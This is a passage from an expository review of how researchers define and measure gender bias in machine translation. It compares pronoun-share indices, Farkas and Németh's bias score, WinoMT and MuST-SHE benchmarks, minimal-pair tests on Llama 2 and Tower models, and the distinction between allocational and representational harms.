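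Cho and colleagues also warned against reading a higher share of "she" as an improvement. A system can favour "he" because masculine words are more common in its training text, which they call volume bias. It can also assign genders according to social prejudice, which can partly offset volume bias in the totals. Google Translate scored better than Papago on their index for occupations (0.255 against 0.221), although its pronouns were more stereotyped, with "he" for engineers and professors and "she" for hairdressers and fashion designers. Papago often used "she" for researchers and engineers and "he" for jobs in cooking. They suspected that Naver had adjusted Papago to reduce bias.

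The index depends only on totals, so it cannot distinguish a system that follows stereotypes from one that chooses pronouns at random. Suppose a test has 50 occupations that people associate with women and 50 that they associate with men. A system that follows the stereotype every time writes "she" in half the sentences and scores 0.5, and a system that chooses at random scores about the same.

Cho and colleagues treated parity as a way to avoid "a hasty guess" when nothing in the sentence settles the person's gender. They did not claim that a system that favours one gender on their test is a biased translator, or that half of the training text should be about women. When a sentence does contain information about gender, they wanted the system to use it, as with a Korean sentence about someone menstruating that Google Translate turned into "He's on a period".

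### The optimal translator

Farkas and Németh (2020), in *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, rejected parity as the expected share. They argued that a departure from 50:50 may only reflect the uneven split between men and women in most occupations. Like Prates and colleagues, they defined bias as an amplification of existing segregation, but they thought the earlier comparison was unfair because it held Google Translate to a standard that no system of its type could meet.

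Google Translate gave the same answer each time it received the same sentence, which makes it difficult to match a workforce share. Suppose that a proportion *s* of the people in an occupation are women, and that a system writes "she" in a proportion *d* of its translations. To match the workforce, *d* has to equal *s*. But a system with one fixed answer per occupation can only have *d* = 1 (always "she") or *d* = 0 (always "he"). Its distance from the workforce share is 1 − *s* if it always writes "she" and *s* if it always writes "he", so it can match the share only if everyone in the occupation is of the same sex. For an occupation with 60% women, the closest it can get is 40 percentage points away.

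The system could still match the workforce as a whole, but doing so can move it further, on average, from the true shares in individual occupations. Suppose there are ten occupations of equal size, each with 40% women. If the system writes "he" for all ten, it is 40 points away from the true share in each. If it instead always writes "she" for four of them, the overall share of "she" rises to 40%, but the system is now 60 points away in those four, and the average distance rises from 40 to 48. The second approach therefore scores better when totals are compared, as Prates and colleagues did in their headline figures, but worse when occupations are compared one by one.

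Farkas and Németh therefore described two "optimal" translators. A probabilistic one would write "she" for 60% of the sentences about an occupation with 60% women. A deterministic one would always use the pronoun of the majority, and this was their benchmark for Google Translate. The share of workers whom the majority pronoun does not fit is the optimal error, E_o. The share whom Google Translate's pronoun does not fit is its own error, E_t. The bias score is

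B = (E_t − E_o) / E_o

For example, 73% of statisticians in Hungary were women, but Google Translate wrote "he". The optimal error is 27 and the actual error is 73, so B = (73 − 27)/27, or 1.7. If Google Translate had written "she", B would have been 0.

When the system uses the minority pronoun, the two errors add up to 100%, so with E_o as a proportion the formula reduces to B = 1/E_o − 2. The score rises steeply as the majority's share of an occupation grows. If the system writes "he", the score is 0.5 for an occupation with 60% women, 3 for 80% and 98 for 99%. The highest score that Farkas and Németh found using Hungarian statistics, 173.44, implies that one sex made up about 99.4% of the occupation's workers. A system that writes "she" for an occupation with 51% women scores 0, although the pronoun is wrong for 49% of the workers.

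### Three standards for the same translations

In April 2020, Farkas and Németh used Google Translate to translate sentences about 742 occupations from Hungarian into English. They used its function for whole documents because the ordinary interface by then showed both "he" and "she" for single sentences. Of the translations, 79% had "he" and 21% had "she". Like the earlier scores, these figures describe the system as it was when tested.

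Farkas and Németh compared these pronouns with the 2011 Hungarian census and with US labour statistics for the same year. They also commissioned a survey of 1,000 Hungarian adults on how masculine or feminine 100 of the occupations seemed. About 200 people rated each occupation on a scale from 1 (very masculine) to 6 (very feminine), and Farkas and Németh converted the ratings into percentages, giving stronger answers more weight. Carpenter, for example, scored 98% masculine.

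| Standard | Wrong pronoun, all occupations | Wrong where "she" was expected | Wrong where "he" was expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungarian workforce | 35% | 67% | 14% |
| US workforce | 44% | 73% | 22% |
| Hungarian public opinion (100 occupations) | 20% | 50% | 4.5% |

By all three standards, the system was much more likely to write "he" where "she" was expected than to make the opposite mistake. This is good evidence of a masculine default, because the result does not depend on the choice between these standards. How biased the system looks does depend on it. (The figures for the two countries are not perfectly comparable, since the US statistics omit military jobs and occupations with fewer than 50,000 workers.)

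The pronouns were closest to public opinion. Farkas and Németh find this plausible because the system learns from what people write, which reflects their perceptions, and perceptions lag behind changes in the labour market. Only 20% of the survey's respondents said they had judged by the proportions of men and women in the jobs. If public opinion is the standard, a system that reproduces every popular stereotype has a bias score of zero, even though Cho and colleagues would call the result prejudice.

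Small changes to the sentence also affected the results. Dropping the Hungarian word for "a" or starting the sentence with a capital letter could change the pronoun. Adding an adjective lowered the share of "she" from 21% to 16% for "good" and to 10% for "bad". Because both adjectives lowered the share, Farkas and Németh suspected that longer sentences make "he" more likely, though they said this needed more evidence. A score for "statistician" therefore depends on the sentence used to test it.

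### Any expected share will do

A more general definition was already available. Shah, Schwartz and Hovy (2019), in *Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models*, set out to unify the ways in which researchers use the word "bias" for programs that process language. They say that a model has an outcome disparity when

Q(Ŷ | A) ≁ P(Y | A)

Here Ŷ is what the model predicts, Y is the outcome in an ideal case, and A is a human attribute such as gender. Q and P are the distributions of the two outcomes, and ≁ means "is dissimilar to". The formula means that the model's predictions differ from an ideal distribution.

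Shah and colleagues call one cause of such a disparity overamplification. In a collection of captioned images, 58% of the captions about a person in a kitchen mentioned a woman, but models trained on the collection predicted a woman 63% of the time. This can happen even if the training data are as they should be.

The translation studies fit this definition once someone specifies the ideal distribution P. For Farkas and Németh, the ideal is the workforce or public opinion. For Prates and colleagues, it is a limit on the share of masculine pronouns. For Cho and colleagues, it is neutral wording or an equal split. Shah and colleagues leave the choice to the researcher and admit that it may be hard, because the current distribution may be unknown, or most people may not consider it ideal, as with the predominance of men in computer science. Where people cannot agree on a distribution for moral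 reasons, Shah and colleagues suggest agreeing on a direction, such as moving towards equal use of pronouns for computer scientists.

The choice of ideal changes the measured disparity. Shah and colleagues propose measuring it as twice the difference between the logarithms of the ideal and predicted probabilities. For the 11.8% share of feminine pronouns that Prates and colleagues found, this gives about 2.2 if the ideal is the workforce average of 35.9%, and about 2.9 if it is 50%. The formula makes the comparison precise, but it provides no basis for preferring either ideal.

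Shah and colleagues add another kind of predictive bias, error disparity, which exists when a model makes larger errors for some people than for others. It brings out a difference between the standards that outcome disparity conceals. Suppose that people translate sentences about real Hungarian statisticians, of whom 73% are women, and that the sentences don't state anyone's gender. A system could follow any of these policies:

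| Policy | Wrong about women | Wrong about men | Wrong overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "she", the majority pronoun | 0% | 100% | 27% |
| Always "he" | 100% | 0% | 73% |
| "She" 73% of the time, as in the workforce | 27% | 73% | 39% |
| "She" half the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Always using the majority pronoun, here "she", gives the fewest errors, but every man gets the wrong pronoun. Matching the workforce share produces more errors because the system has no information about which statisticians are women, so it assigns "he" at random. In general, a system that writes "she" with probability *q* is wrong about women with probability 1 − *q* and about men with probability *q*. These error rates are equal only when *q* is one half. Parity gets half the pronouns wrong, but it is the only one of these policies that treats the two groups alike, which is a reason to favour it beyond a feeling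 that equal numbers are fair.

So Farkas and Németh's deterministic optimal translator has a bias score of zero and the largest possible error disparity. Shah and colleagues would count it as biased, because either type of disparity is enough in their framework.

### What the workforce reveals about one person

The best argument for using workforce figures is that they make guesses more accurate. Someone who must guess an engineer's gender, knowing nothing else, should guess male because most engineers are men. Tversky and Kahneman's participants mistakenly ignored such proportions when they judged whether a man was an engineer or a lawyer.

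But a good bet requires the proportion among people mentioned in the sentences that users translate, which may differ a lot from the proportion in the workforce. A census counts each statistician once, however often anyone writes about them. Newspapers may write mostly about senior doctors, and patients may write about the doctor they saw last week. None of these studies measured who the people in users' sentences were.

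Researchers must also choose which country's workforce to use. Farkas and Németh justified the US figures by the large amount of English in the training text, and the Hungarian figures by the material that Google had gathered from its users since 2014. These are reasons to expect a certain skew in the output, but they do not show that the output ought to have it. In their 2025 review, Savoldi and colleagues criticise the field for relying on US statistics, which may not suit other cultures. Kappl's *Evaluating Gender Bias in German Machine Translation* uses German labour statistics to annotate a test of around 10,000 sentences. This addresses the criticism about US statistics, but employment figures are still the point of reference.

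Even a perfectly chosen proportion describes only a group, so a woman who works as an engineer would get "he" every time because most of her colleagues are men. In Friedman and Nissenbaum's example of fair discrimination, a lender turns people down because of their own missed payments. The sex ratio of a profession is not a fact about the individual engineer in that way, although it may be the only evidence the system has.

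The engineer in *ő egy mérnök* ("he/she is an engineer") is invented, like the Finnish doctor, so there is no actual gender for a translation to guess. Only the pattern across many sentences can be criticized, and the workforce can serve as a standard for that pattern in two ways. Prates and colleagues used it as a ceiling, so a system may write "he" for engineers as often as engineers are men, or less often. Farkas and Németh used it as a target, so "she" for an engineer is an error in the same way as "he" for a nurse.

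The ceiling is easier to defend because it assumes only that translations should not make the labour market look more segregated than it is. The target assumes that translations should mirror the labour market. That needs a further argument, because a system that wrote "she" for some male-dominated occupations would misrepresent current employment but not the source text, which does not mention gender.

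Parity has a similar weakness for single sentences. A translation with one pronoun cannot be half "he" and half "she", and choosing one at random is also a hasty guess. Cho and colleagues accepted this and made neutral wording their final goal rather than a "half-half guess". In English, neutral wording can be as simple as writing "the person", but it is harder to achieve in Spanish.

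## Ignoring gender that the source states (2018 to 2026)

If the source refers to a baker as "she", translating the word into Spanish as *el panadero*, the masculine form, is wrong whatever share of bakers are women, because the translation is judged against the source. In this second technical sense of gender bias, a system is biased if it gets stated gender wrong more often for some people than for others. Shah and colleagues call this an error disparity.

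A system can do well on one part of this definition and badly on the other, so researchers need more than one score. For example, a poor system might be wrong about men and women equally often, and a good one might make very few errors but make all of them about women.

### How WinoMT is built

The best-known test of this kind is WinoMT, which includes the sentence about the janitor and the baker. Stanovsky and colleagues assembled its 3,888 English sentences from two earlier benchmarks for coreference resolution. Each sentence mentions two people, at least one by occupation, and has a pronoun that refers to one of them.

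Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, wrote 720 of the sentences, a set they call Winogender. They chose 60 occupations and wrote two templates for each. In one pair of templates, a paramedic performs CPR on a passenger either "even though she knew it was too late", where "she" is the paramedic, or "even though she was already dead", where "she" is the passenger. Each template comes with "she", "he" and "they", and the second person is either someone specific, like "the passenger", or "someone", which makes 60 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 720 sentences.

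The other 3,168 come from WinoBias, which Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018) introduced in another paper called *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*. Each sentence pairs two of 40 occupations. In some sentences, working out whom the pronoun refers to requires knowledge of the world, as with the baker who messes up the kitchen. In others, grammar is enough. If a counselor asked a guard questions and "praised her for the good work", "her" has to be the guard, because otherwise the sentence would say "herself".

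Zhao and colleagues used US employment figures to decide which occupations are stereotypically female or male. If most people in an occupation are women, a sentence that refers to one of them as "she" is stereotypical, and the same sentence with "he" is anti-stereotypical. Editors (52% women) therefore count as a female role and salespeople (48% women) as a male one, although neither is a strong stereotype.

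They call a coreference system biased if it is more accurate on stereotypical sentences than on anti-stereotypical ones. On sentences that require knowledge of the world, the best system of the time scored 76 on the stereotypical ones and 49 on the anti-stereotypical ones. The gap was smaller, 89 to 75, on sentences that grammar can settle, where the clue is stronger.

To turn this into a test of translation, Stanovsky and colleagues translate the sentences into a language with grammatical gender. One program matches each English word to its translation, and another identifies the gender of the word for the person. The translation is correct if that gender agrees with the English pronoun, so the test needs no reference translation. On samples checked by native speakers, the automatic results matched the speakers' judgments 87% of the time, and the speakers agreed with one another 90% of the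 time. Some disagreements came from ambiguity in the languages themselves, such as Hebrew, where the words for a male and a female baker look the same without vowel marks.

### What the scores measure

WinoMT has three scores. Accuracy is the percentage of sentences in which the person has the right gender. The other two are gaps:

ΔG = F1 for men − F1 for women

ΔS = F1 for stereotypical roles − F1 for anti-stereotypical roles

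F1 combines recall and precision. For women, recall (R) is the share of women whom the system translated with feminine forms, and precision (P) is the share of its feminine forms that referred to women. The formula is F1 = 2PR/(P + R). On a test with equal numbers of men and women, a system that made everyone masculine would have 100% recall and 50% precision for men. Its F1 would be 67% for men and zero for women.

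The first four rows of this table describe hypothetical systems, tested on equal numbers of "he" and "she". The other rows give results that Stanovsky and colleagues reported in 2019.

| System | Accuracy (%) | ΔG | ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always masculine | 50 | 67 | 0 |
| Always the majority gender of the occupation | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Random choice | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Always follows the pronoun | 100 | 0 | 0 |
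| Google Translate, Spanish | 53.1 | 23.4 | 21.3 |
| Google Translate, French | 63.6 | 6.4 | 26.7 |
| Microsoft Translator, German | 74.1 | 0.0 | 30.2 |
| Amazon Translate, Hebrew | 50.5 | 10.3 | 47.3 |
| SYSTRAN, Arabic | 47.0 | 49.4 | 5.3 |

The gaps matter because three of the hypothetical systems have the same accuracy for different reasons. The random system is useless but unbiased by Zhao and colleagues' definition.

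Stanovsky and colleagues tested four commercial systems on up to eight languages, and two academic systems on one language each. All of them did better on stereotypical roles in every language, and all did better on men except Microsoft's system in German. That system had the highest accuracy in the study and did equally well on men and women overall, but it still had a large stereotype gap. Judged only by the stereotype gap (ΔS), SYSTRAN's Arabic translations would be the least biased, but their gap was probably small because the system made nearly everyone masculine.

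Many of the accuracies are close to 50%, and some are below 40%. The scoring counts a sentence as wrong whenever the program can't find a gender in the translation, so an accuracy below 50% is not quite the same as doing worse than a coin toss.

Stanovsky and colleagues then added an adjective to every sentence, "handsome" for men and "pretty" for women. Google Translate had turned the baker into *el panadero*, but it turned "the pretty baker" into *la panadera bonita*. Google Translate's accuracy rose from 53.1% to 63.5% in Spanish, from 37.7% to 48.9% in Russian and from 38.4% to 42.9% in Ukrainian. The baker's translation became feminine only after "pretty" was added, although "she" already stated the baker's gender and "pretty" does not. The experiment would have been more informative if it had also used "pretty" for men. If "pretty" turned a baker called "he" into *la panadera*, that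 would show the adjective overriding the pronoun, not just adding to it.

The baker is an odd example of a stereotype, though. According to WinoBias, 65% of American bakers are women, so a baker called "she" is in a stereotypical role. The masculine translation looks more like the masculine default than an assumption that bakers are men.

### Shortcuts in machines and in people

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, offer an explanation for errors like these. They define a shortcut as a rule that works on data resembling the training data but fails when conditions change. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers moved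 the shapes around, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned the positions instead of the shapes.

They sort the rules a network might learn into nested groups: rules that fit the training examples, those that also work on new examples of the same kind, and those that still work when the examples differ systematically. Shortcuts are the rules in the second group but not the third. An ordinary test set can't reveal them because it has the same regularities as the training data.

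One such rule could be to translate "mechanic" as masculine. If most mechanics in a system's training text are men, the rule will usually be right on similar text, even if the system ignores pronouns. WinoMT has as many women as men in each occupation, so the rule fails half the time there. More training text would not necessarily help, because large datasets usually contain shortcut opportunities too, according to Geirhos and colleagues. *Gender Inflected or Bias Inflicted* (2023), which adapts WinoMT to translation from Hindi into English, states that a model that is bad at coreference becomes gender-biased when it relies on biased correlations instead.

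The 2021 review by Savoldi and colleagues connects this idea to the psychology of heuristics. Tversky and Kahneman compared heuristics to judging distance by how blurred an object looks, which works most of the time but fails in predictable cases. The same is true when a translation system relies on occupation to infer gender.

The analogy is weaker on effort. People use heuristics because the full calculation is hard or impossible for them, but a conventional neural system does about the same amount of calculation for each word whichever cue decides the result. When Geirhos and colleagues call shortcuts easier for a network, they mean easier to learn.

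People may share the association, but they can also overrule it more readily when a pronoun contradicts it. Rudinger and colleagues begin with an old riddle about a surgeon who refuses to operate on a boy because "he's my son", although the boy's father has just died. Most people reportedly fail to realise that the surgeon is his mother. But when Rudinger and colleagues asked people whom the pronouns in the Winogender sentences referred to, they gave the intended answer 94.9% of the time.

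The standard of correctness also differs. Tversky and Kahneman could check answers by counting the names on a list, but Geirhos and colleagues say that the intended solution to a task is "in the eye of the beholder", and that a network could not infer the difference between the shortcut and the intended rule from its training data. In the experiment with stars and moons, using position solved the problem the network had been given. They also warn against assuming that a machine that performs like a person uses the same strategy. The same caution applies to failures, so a translation that makes a nurse feminine and a doctor masculine is not evidence that the system has anything like a belief about women.

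This account of bias does not cover the Finnish doctor, whose gender the source does not state. A system that relies on the usual gender of doctors is using the only evidence it has. If the doctor were "she" in the source, relying on the same statistic would be a shortcut.

### The speaker's own gender

The woman who writes "I am happy" is a harder case because her English sentence does not state her gender. Vanmassenhove and colleagues supplied this information by adding a tag, such as "FEMALE", to the start of each English sentence from the European Parliament. They trained systems for ten languages on the tagged text and compared them with systems trained without tags.

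BLEU measures, on a scale of 0 to 100, how closely a translation's wording matches a human translation. In French, the tags raised the BLEU score from 37.82 to 39.26. On sentences with "I", the system without tags scored 39.00 for men and 37.32 for women, and the tags narrowed that difference from about 1.7 points to 1.1. On all sentences together, the untagged system scored slightly higher for women, so their disadvantage was limited to sentences in which speakers refer to themselves. However, the men's and women's sentences were different and may not have been equally difficult. The tags made no significant difference in Spanish, and they lowered the score in Finnish, which does not mark the speaker's gender.

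The tags also affected word choice. For female speakers, the tagged French system sometimes used *je pense* ("I think") instead of the more confident *je crois* ("I believe"). In the French data, *crois* was the 303rd most frequent word for men and the 373rd for women, while *pense* had nearly the same rank for both. Vanmassenhove and colleagues treat this as a better match to how women speak. But a woman who wants to sound certain might object to a system that makes her less assertive because of her sex. Preserving a supposedly female style is a different aim from preserving her gender in *heureuse*, and it could itself introduce a stereotype.

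Hovy, Bianchi and Fornaciari (2020), in *You Sound Just Like Your Father*, looked only at style. They collected online reviews in five languages, about 400 in each, and half or nearly half of the reviewers were women. They translated the reviews with Google Translate, Bing and DeepL. For each language, they had also trained a program to guess a reviewer's gender from short sequences of characters.

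The German program attributed 48% of the German reviews to women, but the English program attributed only 35 to 37% of their English translations to women, depending on the system. Italian showed a similar drop, Dutch a small one, and French almost none. Translation into English also made authors seem older. English reviews translated into Dutch and Italian seemed more male, but 58 or 59% of those translated into German seemed female.

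Hovy and colleagues suggest that the systems learned from too much writing by older men. This is plausible but does not easily explain the German result. The programs were also not very accurate, with F1 scores of 0.62 to 0.66. Savoldi and colleagues note that the study did not examine which word choices were responsible. The English program learned from reviews by Americans, so it could have mistaken some features of translated English for signs of a male author.

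The study widens the definition of bias, because translations can count as biased even when no individual word in them is wrong. The evidence is a difference between two shares, much as in the studies that counted "he" and "she". Here, though, the expected share is a fact about the authors, so researchers don't have to choose between parity and census figures.

In *Gender in Danger?* (2020), Bentivogli, Savoldi and colleagues combined the two kinds of case in a benchmark called MuST-SHE. It has 2,136 segments of TED talks by 273 speakers, translated into Italian or French. In about half, the speakers talk about themselves, as in "I was born and brought up in Mumbai", and only the voice gives a clue to their gender. In the rest, the words contain a clue, such as "she", "mom" or a man's name.

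Each segment has a correct translation and a "wrong" one that differs only in the gender of the relevant words (*nata* or *nato* for "born"). Bentivogli and colleagues compared each system's output with both translations. They tested an end-to-end system, which translates directly from the audio, and a cascade, which transcribes the speech and then translates the text. They also tested the same cascade with a tag for the speaker's gender. The table, calculated from their figures for Italian, shows how often the gender was right when a system used one of the two expected forms of a word.

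| System | Speaker, feminine | Speaker, masculine | Clue in the words, feminine | Clue in the words, masculine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | 32% | 77% | 76% | 83% |
| Cascade with tag | 81% | 94% | 75% | 84% |
| End-to-end | 50% | 87% | 66% | 83% |

For the plain cascade, the difference between feminine and masculine was 45 percentage points when speakers talked about themselves and 7 points (only about 1 in French) when the words contained a clue to gender. Most of the disadvantage for women in these talks therefore came from information the translation component never received. The cascade didn't ignore a stated gender, but its errors still affected mainly women. Whether it counts as biased depends on whether bias is defined by how a system handles its source or by who gets the wrong translation.

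The end-to-end system did better for female speakers, presumably because it could use the speaker's voice. But speakers do not state their gender by how they sound. Savoldi and colleagues advise against inferring a speaker's gender from a first name because this makes assumptions about the person's identity, and the same objection seems to apply to inferring it from pitch.

Results on MuST-SHE also show that BLEU reveals little about gender accuracy. The tag barely changed the cascade's BLEU score for Italian (24.1 without it and 23.8 with it), although it made the gender forms for speakers much more accurate. Only about 2,000 of the benchmark's 30,000 words mark gender. The small BLEU differences that Vanmassenhove and colleagues found could therefore hide much larger differences in how often the systems used the right forms for women.

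### Objections to the tests

Bentivogli and colleagues object that artificial sentences cover few kinds of gender marking and may give misleading results. Stanovsky and colleagues accept that their WinoMT sentences are synthetic and that developers could easily tune a system to do well on them. Savoldi and colleagues point out that MuST-SHE, which uses real talks, counts all gendered words alike and so can't show whether errors follow stereotypes. WinoMT can show this because it puts men and women into the same roles.

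A more serious problem is that some WinoMT sentences are ambiguous. In "The lawyer yelled at the hairdresser because he did a bad job", "he" is meant to be the hairdresser, but a lawyer who has just lost a case might also yell at someone. Rudinger and colleagues measured the roughly 95% agreement among human readers on their own 720 sentences, so it does not show that readers would agree on the whole benchmark. They list human validation as one of the differences between their set and WinoBias, which supplies more than four-fifths of WinoMT.

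Ambiguous sentences lower a system's accuracy, and they can also create a stereotype gap, even though WinoBias uses each sentence with both pronouns. If it is unclear who did a bad job, "she" makes the hairdresser somewhat more likely, because most hairdressers are women. A careful human reader might use that evidence too, so part of ΔS could reflect reasonable guesses about unclear sentences. But Zhao and colleagues' systems also had a gap on the sentences that grammar can settle, which suggests that such guesses don't explain all of ΔS.

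A system can pass such a test and still be biased. Rudinger and colleagues say that their sentences may demonstrate bias in a system "but not prove its absence", and Zhao and colleagues say much the same about WinoBias. Zhao and colleagues also retrained a system on text with the men and women swapped, along with other changes, and the gap on the harder sentences fell from 26.6 points to 1.1. The average score barely moved, from 62.7 to 63.4, so the system still made many mistakes, but they no longer favoured the stereotype. The result does not show how the system would handle occupations outside the list of 40, or how a translation system would handle a woman's "I am happy".

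It is also unclear what a system's failure on a benchmark means. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) examined four benchmarks, including WinoBias and Winogender, and found that such benchmarks often lack a clear statement of what they measure. *WinoPron* (2024), a revision of Winogender, points out more specifically that a system may choose the wrong person either because it associates a pronoun with an occupation or because it can't do the task at all.

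### Failing to use the pronoun, or leaning towards one gender

In *Are We Paying Attention to Her?*, Manna, Alishahi and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these possibilities for translation into Italian. They define gender bias as a tendency to fall back on learned statistical associations instead of consistently using the context. To measure it, they took pairs of WinoMT sentences that differ only in the pronoun, such as "The analyst consulted with the librarian because she knows a lot about books" and the same sentence with "he". This pair counts as correct only if the system writes *la bibliotecaria* for the first sentence and *il bibliotecario* for the second. Minimal Pair Accuracy is the percentage of correct pairs.

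A system that always writes *il meccanico* for "mechanic" gets half of the individual sentences right but none of the pairs. A system that chose a gender at random for each sentence would get about a quarter of the pairs right, so a lower score suggests that the system uses the same gender whatever the pronoun is, rather than choosing at random.

Three systems built on the older encoder-decoder design got 6%, 30% and 38% of the pairs right. All three translated the librarian correctly, using the masculine when the pronoun was "he", but none wrote *la meccanica* when the mechanic was "she". Between 62% and 82% of the correct pairs involved occupations in which most workers are women.

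Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) added a second measure, Prior Bias, in *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*. The group replaced the pronouns in WinoMT with "they", which removed the clue to the person's gender, and calculated the proportions of masculine and feminine forms in the translations. Prior Bias shows which gender a system tends towards when the sentence gives no indication, while the pairs show whether a pronoun can change the outcome.

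They applied both measures to three related language models. Llama 2 is a general-purpose model. TowerBase is Llama 2 trained further on text in several languages, including parallel text, and TowerInstruct is TowerBase trained further to follow translation instructions.

| Model | Accuracy for men | Accuracy for women | Correct pairs | Masculine forms with "they" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 80.8% | 23.3% | 13.1% | 85.3% |
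| TowerBase | 78.4% | 22.6% | 12.3% | 85.6% |
| TowerInstruct | 72.9% | 52.0% | 36.7% | 75.2% |

The extra translation data in TowerBase made almost no difference. Training on instructions nearly tripled the number of correct pairs compared with Llama 2 and reduced the share of masculine forms by about ten percentage points. Correct pairs were divided evenly between mostly female and mostly male occupations. But the gap between men and women narrowed partly because there were more errors about men, so measuring only the gap would overstate the improvement.

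To see what had changed inside the models, Manna and colleagues examined attention weights, the numbers that determine how much each word contributes to the model's processing of another. In one part of the network, the weight on "she" or "her" while the model wrote the occupation rose from 0.11 in Llama 2 to 0.17 in TowerBase and 0.19 in TowerInstruct. TowerBase gave the pronoun more weight than Llama 2 did but translated no better. They caution that this correlational evidence does not establish that the weights caused the improvement.

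These models date from 2023 and 2024 and are small, with seven billion parameters each, so the figures can't show how often the much stronger models of late 2026 make the same errors. Manna and colleagues report that in September 2025 ChatGPT translated a housekeeper referred to as "he" as *la governante* and a farmer referred to as "she" as *il contadino*. These two examples show that a widely used system could still make such errors, but not how often.

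Separating a system's failure to follow stated gender from its prior leaning toward one gender helps to locate a fault. If a system ignores "she", its leaning determines which gender it writes instead. If it always followed the pronoun, even a strong leaning would never affect a sentence with stated gender. Such a system would get every pair right and could still write masculine forms for 85% of the people called "they".

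That system would be unbiased by Manna and colleagues' own definition, which covers only sources that state gender, even though it would have a high masculine score on a measure called Prior Bias. Manna and colleagues acknowledge that the sentences with "they" have no correct answer. Anyone who objected to the 85% would again have to decide what share to expect.

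## The demand to say who is harmed and why (2017 to 2021)

From 2017, some researchers argued that anyone who calls a system biased is judging that it does something bad, and should start by explaining what is bad about it and for whom, not by choosing an expected share of masculine forms. The argument began outside translation and reached MT in 2020 and 2021.

### Two kinds of harm

In 2017, Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach presented a paper in Philadelphia that divided the harms of machine learning into two kinds. Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, presented the distinction to a much larger audience that year in a keynote at a leading machine-learning conference. Gizmodo's *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias* reports that she began by discussing the word "bias". In the field, it already had a mathematical meaning, usually an error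 of estimation or an unrepresentative sample, and researchers talked less about their systems' unequal effects on different groups.

An allocational harm (Crawford said "allocative") occurs when a system unfairly gives or withholds an opportunity or resource. Crawford's example was a bank whose program keeps refusing mortgages to women. A representational harm occurs when a system stereotypes or demeans a group and so helps keep it in a lower social position, even if nobody loses a loan or a job. For instance, some software mistakenly classified East Asian people as blinking when they smiled.

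The same behaviour can cause both allocational and representational harm. Crawford cited a 2013 report by Latanya Sweeney, who found that searches for names that sounded black brought up advertisements for criminal background checks. An employer who saw them might reject an applicant, which would be an allocational harm. Crawford thought the association with crime was also harmful outside hiring, because it affects how society sees black people. According to *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (2018), she also argued that biases that cause representational harm are at the root of all allocational harm. The distinction between the two harms does not depend on this much stronger claim.

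Technical work had concentrated on allocational harm, which is easier to count because it occurs as separate events. An auditor can, for example, add up a bank's loan refusals for men and women. Edenberg and Wood (2023), in *Disambiguating Algorithmic Bias*, describe representational harms as long-term and diffuse, and therefore difficult to formalise. One of the types they list from Crawford is "ex-nomination", which means treating a group as the norm by not naming it, as when people say "athlete" for men and "female athlete" for women. Romaine's 155 phrases like "lady doctor" follow the same pattern.

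*Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a review by Sun and colleagues, applied the distinction to language technology. It classified a model's better performance on data associated with the majority gender as allocation bias, and learned associations between gender and certain concepts as representation bias.

### Why the choice of measure depends on the wrong

The philosophers Bruce Glymour and Jonathan Herington made a related argument about statistics in 2019. They sorted measures of algorithmic bias into four groups. The examples here use a lender that scores each applicant.

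| Measure | The lender is biased if |
|---|---|
| Procedural bias | Scores depend on the applicant's sex |
| Outcome bias | Approvals depend on the applicant's sex |
| Behaviour-relative error bias | Men and women who would both repay tend to get different scores |
| Score-relative error bias | Men and women with the same score repay at different rates |

These measures can conflict. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, and that 60 of the men and 40 of the women would repay. A lender that forecasts perfectly approves only those people. It makes no errors about either sex, but it approves 60% of the men and 40% of the women. To approve 50 of each, it would have to refuse ten men who would repay and accept ten women who would not. It would then wrongly refuse 17% of the men who would repay and none of the women who would.

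Glymour and Herington used diagrams of cause and effect to show that, under standard assumptions, some such trade-offs are unavoidable. They then asked which moral concern each measure serves. People usually defend the two measures of error as protection against disparate impact, where a rule that looks neutral harms one group more. Glymour and Herington argued that they are better understood as complicated and unreliable measures of disparate treatment, where a system treats people differently because of their group. The right measure of disparate treatment also depends on why one thinks it is wrong.

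Translation shows why researchers can't choose a measure of bias before they say what harm it should detect. A lender's credit score should perhaps not depend on sex at all. But when an English sentence calls a baker "she", the Spanish word for "baker" should depend on the baker's gender. A system that made every baker masculine would pass a test for independence from gender, even though this is the behaviour people complain about.

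### What 146 papers gave as their reasons

In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) examined whether researchers gave moral reasons when they wrote about bias in natural language processing (NLP), the field that includes MT. They searched the field's main archive for papers on "bias" or "fairness" available before May 2020 and followed citations to find others. They kept papers on social bias in systems for written text and discarded those on inductive bias and other technical meanings. Their claim that the analysis of bias is "inherently normative" (concerned with what ought to be) therefore doesn't apply to Mitchell's sense of the word.

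This left 146 papers, of which 54 were about word embeddings, 20 about coreference resolution and only 8 about MT. Blodgett and colleagues classified each paper by its stated motivation and by what its technique could measure or reduce. A paper could fall into several categories.

| Category | Papers, by motivation | Papers, by technique |
|---|---|---|
| Allocational harms | 30 | 4 |
| Other representational harms | 52 | 43 |
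| Stereotyping | 50 | 58 |
| Questionable correlations | 47 | 42 |
| Surveys, frameworks and meta-analyses | 20 | 20 |
| Vague or unstated | 23 | 0 |

"Other representational harms" include language that demeans a group or misstates its share of the population, and worse system performance for some groups. "Questionable correlations" are links between a system's behaviour and features of language that people associate with a group.

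The largest mismatch is in the first row. Thirty papers mentioned allocational harms as a reason for their work, but only four papers proposed a way to measure or reduce them. The lists in the appendix show that only two of those four were among the thirty. (A few of the others were surveys, which would not normally propose a technique.)

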